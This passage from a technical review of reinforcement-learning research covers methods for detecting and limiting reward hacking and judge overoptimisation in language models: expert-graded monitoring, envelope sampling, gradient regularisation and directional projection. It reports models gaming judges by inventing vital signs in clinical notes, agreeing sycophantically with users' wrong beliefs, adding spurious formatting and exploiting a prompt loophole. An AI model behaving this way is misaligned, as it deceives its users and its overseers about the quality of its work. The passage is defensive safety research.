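Some of the 14.3-point deficit comes from the set-up. The 380-token output limit cut off 73 per cent of the untrained model's attempts, so part of what every model learned was to finish in time. With a 768-token limit, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points. The researchers then gave the step reward as much training time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its whole token budget, and the deficit shrank to 3.3 points. Three other versions of the step reward also failed to beat outcome-only GRPO under these conditions. The two closest, one with a single continuation per cut and one that took four optimiser steps on each batch, were 1.1 points behind. For the single-continuation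 version, the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

Measuring a small gain reliably takes many runs. The critic comparison used 24 pairs of runs, about 23 GPU-hours in total, to measure a difference to within about 0.5 to 1 point. In a smaller test on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, one rule for choosing prompts led by 1.0 point over six pairs of runs, but the lead vanished over 18 new pairs.

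A gain can also come from a badly tuned baseline. The same rule gained 1.9 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when both methods used the strict checker. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO gained just as much without changing the choice of prompts. When the researchers trained for twice as long at the original learning rate, the rule's lead fell to 0.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

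All models in the equal-cost runs had 4 billion parameters or fewer and trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The step-reward runs used only Qwen models. The balance between generating text and updating weights may be different at larger scales, and so may the value of step credit on much longer solutions.

A short run can also miss overoptimisation of a judge or reward model, because overoptimisation may begin only after the run ends. The medical judge used by Yang and colleagues would have passed a 50-step pilot, since training against it went wrong only after about step 240.

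## Checking a proxy reward during training

Overoptimisation can begin hundreds of steps into a run, so a developer also has to check the proxy during training. The most direct check is to have an expert grade some of the current model's outputs. Expert grades are scarce, so the developer needs to know how many the check requires, which outputs to have graded, and whether a more readily available signal could replace the grades.

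### Agreement on fresh outputs

Ye and Benton track the *advantage correlation* between proxy and expert. For each prompt, they correlate the proxy and expert advantages of several outputs, and they then average over prompts:

$$\bar\rho=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_P A_T\mid x]}{\sigma_P(x)\,\sigma_T(x)}\right],$$

where $\sigma_P(x)$ and $\sigma_T(x)$ are the standard deviations of the two advantages on prompt $x$. By the covariance identity, a positive correlation on a prompt means that a small tilt towards the proxy raises expert reward on that prompt.

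They found that a clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 expert grades. The standard error of a correlation near 0.3 is about $0.9/\sqrt n$, or 0.09 for 100 graded outputs and 0.03 for 1,000. The candidate judges in their experiments differed by about 0.1, so ranking them with 100 grades would often have given the wrong order.

The experiments cover two tasks with no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proxy was a judge built from the same model as the policy, so the expert was much stronger than both. Training directly on the expert's scores, with around 100,000 graded outputs, raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research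 plans. Ye and Benton call this gain the performance gap and report what share of it each method that uses fewer expert grades recovers.

### Train, check, relabel, update

The version of their method that needs the fewest grades changes only the judge's prompt. The expert grades fresh outputs from the current policy. A strong model then writes 20 candidate rubrics for the story judge (10 for the research plans), each based on ten graded examples. The researchers measure each candidate's advantage correlation on 800 to 960 graded outputs and train for 50 steps on the average score from the best three. The expert then grades 100 new outputs. Training continues unless the expert's average score has clearly fallen, in which case the cycle starts again with new grades and new rubrics. Most of the expert grades are used to choose between rubrics and check for overoptimisation, not to write the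 rubrics.

The other main version fine-tunes the judge on the expert's written critiques and scores. It updates the judge at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, using grades of the current policy's outputs.

| How the judge learns from the expert | Stories: share of gap recovered | Research plans: share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No learning; training stops when the expert's score falls | 8% | 39% |
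| New rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer grades |
| Fine-tuning on fewer grades | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more grades | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For research plans, rewriting the rubric was no better than stopping training with the original judge in time. For stories, rewriting helped, but nearly all the gain came before the second set of rubrics. After 350 steps of training, even rubrics based on fresh grades generally agreed with the expert less than the first rubrics had at step 0. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation hard to reverse, which is a weakness in a cycle that updates the judge only after the expert's score falls.

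Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the judge learned from the critiques. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the most heavily trained critique-based judge, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps after every update. Each update sharply raised the judge's advantage correlation, and policy training then lowered it again. A high correlation just after relabelling therefore does not show how long it will last.

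In another experiment, the researchers used the story judge from each successive round of fine-tuning to train a new policy from the start. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs from near the original model. After several hundred steps, the later judges agreed with the expert better than the earlier ones did. The later judges also recovered the full gap, but the first-round judge, which had seen grades only of the original model's outputs, did not.

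The main limitation is that Ye and Benton used a language model as the expert, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Its grades were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between repeated scores for the same story. They also ran each method only once or twice. The step at which overoptimisation began varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a stopping point found in one run may not suit another.

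### Positive correlation with falling expert reward

In some later rounds of the rubric runs, the advantage correlation was positive while expert reward fell. One possible reason is that the average correlation gives every prompt equal weight. Algorithms like GRPO rescale the proxy advantages to the same standard deviation on every prompt, so the first-order change in expert reward on a prompt is proportional to the correlation times the standard deviation of the expert's scores. Suppose that on nine prompts the correlation is +0.3 and expert scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. On a tenth prompt, where some stories degenerate into nonsense, the correlation is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 20. The average correlation is +0.22, but the average of correlation times standard deviation is −0.46, so expert reward falls. A developer who already has the grades can calculate this second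 average without collecting more.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a forecast based on gradients also failed. At each step, Ye and Benton multiplied the actual weight update by an estimate of the expert reward's gradient, then added up the predicted changes. The forecast was overwhelmingly positive even while expert reward was falling. At step 560 of one run, it correctly predicted a fall, but the actual fall was much larger. They suggest that gains are gradual while losses can be sudden, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. In one run, expert reward dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories became enormously long and switched languages.

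Each batch in the story runs contained 64 outputs. If a new kind of failure has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each output, more than half of the batches will contain no example of it, and forecasts made from those batches can't reflect it.

The estimate may also be biased upwards. Ye and Benton compute the expert gradient by replacing proxy rewards with expert rewards in the policy gradient, which suggests that both gradients came from the same outputs. As in the test of step rewards, gradients from the same sample can agree more closely than gradients from separate samples.

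### Choosing which outputs to label

The judge that learned only from the original model's outputs failed later in training. Dandapanthula and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this and a rule for choosing better outputs to label. In their procedure, the developer labels a small sample, corrects the judge, and then trains the original model using the corrected judge.

Let $q$ be the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label, and $\hat r$ the corrected judge. Performance is expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and the *regret* is how much of it the developer loses by training on $\hat r$ instead of the true reward $r_T$. If $\pi_t$ is the exponential tilt towards the mixture $(1-t)\,\hat r+t\,r_T$, then

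$$\text{regret}=\beta\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r_T-\hat r)\,dt\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}\;\mathrm{Var}_q(r_T-\hat r).$$

The maximum, called the *coverage factor*, is large if some output is common under one of the tilted policies but rare in the labelled sample. The variance is the judge's remaining error, measured on the outputs the developer chose to label.

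The earlier exploit example shows how the remaining error and the coverage factor trade off. The exploit has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, and the judge overrates it by 3. At β = 5, the judge-optimised policy produces it 58 per cent of the time. If the developer has not yet corrected the judge and $q$ is the reference policy, the remaining error is only 0.009, but the coverage factor is 583. If $q$ is instead the judge-optimised policy, the error is 2.19 and the coverage factor is 2.4. The bound is about 13 in both cases (the actual regret is 1.6), but finding an exploit takes far fewer labels under the judge-optimised policy. Four labelled samples from that policy have a 97 per cent chance of including one, whereas about 3,000 samples from the reference policy are needed for a 95 per cent chance.

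Labelling only outputs from the judge-optimised policy would be simplest, but the developer would seldom see good outputs that the judge underrates, because optimisation makes them rare. *Envelope sampling* is meant to catch these as well as outputs the judge overrates. It starts from a set of rewards close to the judge's, and for each output it takes the highest probability that any reward in the set could produce by tilting. Rescaled to sum to one, these probabilities form the envelope. A theorem that Shtarkov proved in 1987 implies that no other choice of $q$ has a smaller worst-case coverage factor over the set.

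Dandapanthula and colleagues limit both the range and the standard deviation of the difference between the judge and any reward in the set. When the limit $S$ on the range is the stricter of the two, an output with probability $s$ under the judge-optimised policy gets the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta S}}.$$

To sample from the envelope, a developer draws outputs from the judge-optimised policy and keeps each one with probability $e^{-\beta S}w(s)$. This favours outputs that the policy rarely produces. In the exploit example, the labelled sample would be made up as follows.

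| Source of the labelled outputs | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Share of draws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | all |
| Judge-optimised policy | 0.024 | 0.393 | 0.583 | all |
| Envelope, $S=0.5$ | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Envelope, $S=3$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | one in a million |

The guarantee requires the chosen set to contain both the true reward and the corrected judge, so $S$ must be at least 3 here. The sampling procedure is unworkable at that value. The alternative is to fine-tune the model with a bonus for rare outputs, but the paper tests this only on problems small enough to list every output.

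The developer also doesn't know how far the true reward lies from the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues write that the assumption typically cannot be verified. They choose $S$ to give a convenient acceptance rate, not from knowledge of the judge's worst error. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Clinical notes and sycophancy

In the clinical experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical consultations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored how complete each note was, so it rewarded notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure readings. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's rubric to fix its disagreements with those labels. Three or more invented vital signs appeared in 1.6 per cent of the original model's notes, so a random sample of eight has a 12 per cent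 chance of including at least one such note.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The trained models' results are averages over three random seeds after 128 updates. The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but the quality gain over the untrained model was negligible. The rewritten rubrics suggest how it worked. Rubrics based on envelope samples gave the minimum score for any invented vital sign, while those based on the original model's notes only capped or reduced the score.

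The sycophancy experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, could give either the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. An exact tilt towards the judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labelled samples from the original model left the error rate above 33 per cent, while correcting it with 256 envelope samples lowered the rate to 2.1 per cent.

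Each label in this experiment corrected the judge only on the answer it covered, so every overrated answer needed its own label. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. This ratio is close to the paper's proven result for a simplified case. If $K$ equally likely bad outputs have total probability $\epsilon$, sampling from the original model takes roughly $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels as envelope sampling. A rubric can generalise from a few examples, as the clinical experiment shows, so the advantage of envelope sampling may be much smaller in practice.

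Neither experiment shows that the envelope's extra weighting matters. In the clinical experiment, the sampler kept about 80 per cent of the notes it drew, so the share of any kind of note could differ by at most 20 percentage points from its share under the judge-optimised model. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that plain samples from the judge-optimised model were enough in both tasks. The weighting did help in simulations where the judge overrated several rare outputs by different amounts.

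Ye and Benton found something similar when they looked for the most informative outputs to show their judge. From a pool of about 100 outputs, they chose either those on which the judge was least consistent or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither rule improved the advantage correlation more than choosing at random. Which policy writes the outputs seems to matter more than which of its outputs the expert grades.

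### The size of the gradient

Some methods monitor the optimiser instead and need few or no true labels. However, a signal computed without true labels is the same whatever the developer wants. For example, the mathematics checker described earlier accepted answers outside the required box. Whether training on it was misaligned depended on whether the developer needed the box, but the weight updates were identical either way. Such a signal can indicate misalignment only if misaligned updates have some distinctive form.

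Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the proxy reward. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of some odd formatting, though a nearly identical answer without it scores badly. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, subtracts a penalty on the gradient's squared length from the training objective:

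$$J_P(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g_P\|^2.$$

The gradient of this expression is $g_P-\gamma Hg_P$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J_P$. Computing $H$ for a language model is infeasible, but the product $Hg_P$ is easy to estimate. The training code takes a tiny trial step along $g_P$, computes the gradient again, and divides the change by the size of the trial step. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs.

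The penalty slows training where the slope is getting steeper and speeds it up where the slope is levelling off. This can change the path training takes, and so which maximum it reaches first. It doesn't change which policy scores highest on the proxy, because the gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero at any exact maximum, whether sharp or flat.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a link between sharpness and error. If the true reward changes little between similar outputs, a proxy that gives similar outputs very different scores must be wrong about some of them. Suppose that 10 per cent of the pairs of outputs a policy produces are similar enough for their true rewards to differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 3. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences is then at least 0.02 above the minimum. A proxy can also vary smoothly and still be wrong. The proof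 assumes that outputs are continuous and normally distributed, which isn't true of text. It also requires a measure of similarity under which the true reward changes slowly, but in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

The experimental results are better than one would expect from this theory. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K math problems after training on either grades from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge or a rule-based checker.

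| Method | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, checker | 1.5B model, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The gains are largest with the judge, which models learned to exploit by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the difference. When they did tune it, on a set of general instructions, gradient regularisation still did better, though by less. Its outputs beat the reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 52.8 per cent under a KL penalty. The margin was about 1.6 percentage points for the two smaller models.

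A developer might be able to use the gradient's length as a warning. In one of the judge runs, it rose just as true accuracy began to fall. In another experiment, the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. After each replacement, the gradient first grew and then shrank, and the reward model's error on the current outputs fell as the gradient shrank.

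But useful learning also lengthens the gradient. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, controlled by a single logit, and the reward is perfect, the slope of expected reward is $p(1-p)$, which grows 25-fold as $p$ rises from 1 to 50 per cent. The gradient lengthens here because learning has sped up, not because it has gone wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a flat but incorrect maximum, in which case the gradient's length would be misleading, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

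### The direction of the weight update

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) look at the update's direction instead of its size. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving them. The true reward was the model's score on held-out problems without the loophole.

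For each weight matrix, the researchers take the total change since the start of training and split it into parts by singular value decomposition. Each part links one pattern in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The main direction is the output direction of the largest part. To measure drift, they compare the main directions at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction has not turned.

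In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run that exploited the loophole, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. But the model in that run was already earning a proxy reward near 0.9 from the loophole within about 50 steps, so comparing steps 20 and 80 can't show whether the similarity drops early enough to serve as a warning.

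Deng and colleagues also use direction to constrain training. They first train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and find the $K$ largest output directions of the resulting weight change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along these directions, emphasising the larger ones. They compare this projection with plain training, gradient regularisation and SAM, another method that favours flat maxima.

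| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

An epoch is one pass through the training problems. Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This may be because a loophole that works on every problem is the kind of flat but wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warn about. However, too weak a regularisation penalty would have given the same result.

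The projection did far better, but the table may overstate how well the versions with five and ten directions work. If the stated batch size counts outputs, an epoch is about 95 steps, so two epochs end near step 190. Deng and colleagues say that these versions stayed free of hacking until step 200, about ten steps later. Only the version with a single direction stayed free of hacking for all 400 steps. Projection also discards most of each gradient, so some of the delay may come from slower learning overall. Training with the same number of random directions would show how much the clean data contributed.

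Projection can't correct a misaligned proxy, even with a perfect trusted direction. Projecting $g_P$ onto the direction of the true gradient $g_T$ leaves the inner product $\langle g_P,g_T\rangle$ unchanged, so a step that would have lowered the true objective still lowers it. Projection removes only the component of $g_P$ orthogonal to $g_T$, which is useful when the shortcut lies in that component, as it may have done here. With a poorly chosen direction, projection can even make a helpful step harmful. For example, if $g_P=(1,3)$ and $g_T=(-1,1)$, their inner product is +2, but keeping only the first coordinate of $g_P$ changes it to −1.

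A model that learns a legitimate new skill might also drift from the directions of its first few steps, and a shortcut that follows those trusted directions would cause no visible drift. Drift is therefore evidence of unusual change, and a developer could use it to decide when to pay for expert grades. The paper is a preliminary study of one 3-billion-parameter model. Its drift measurements compare one clean run with one that exploited the loophole, so they give no estimate of how often a harmless run would raise a false alarm.
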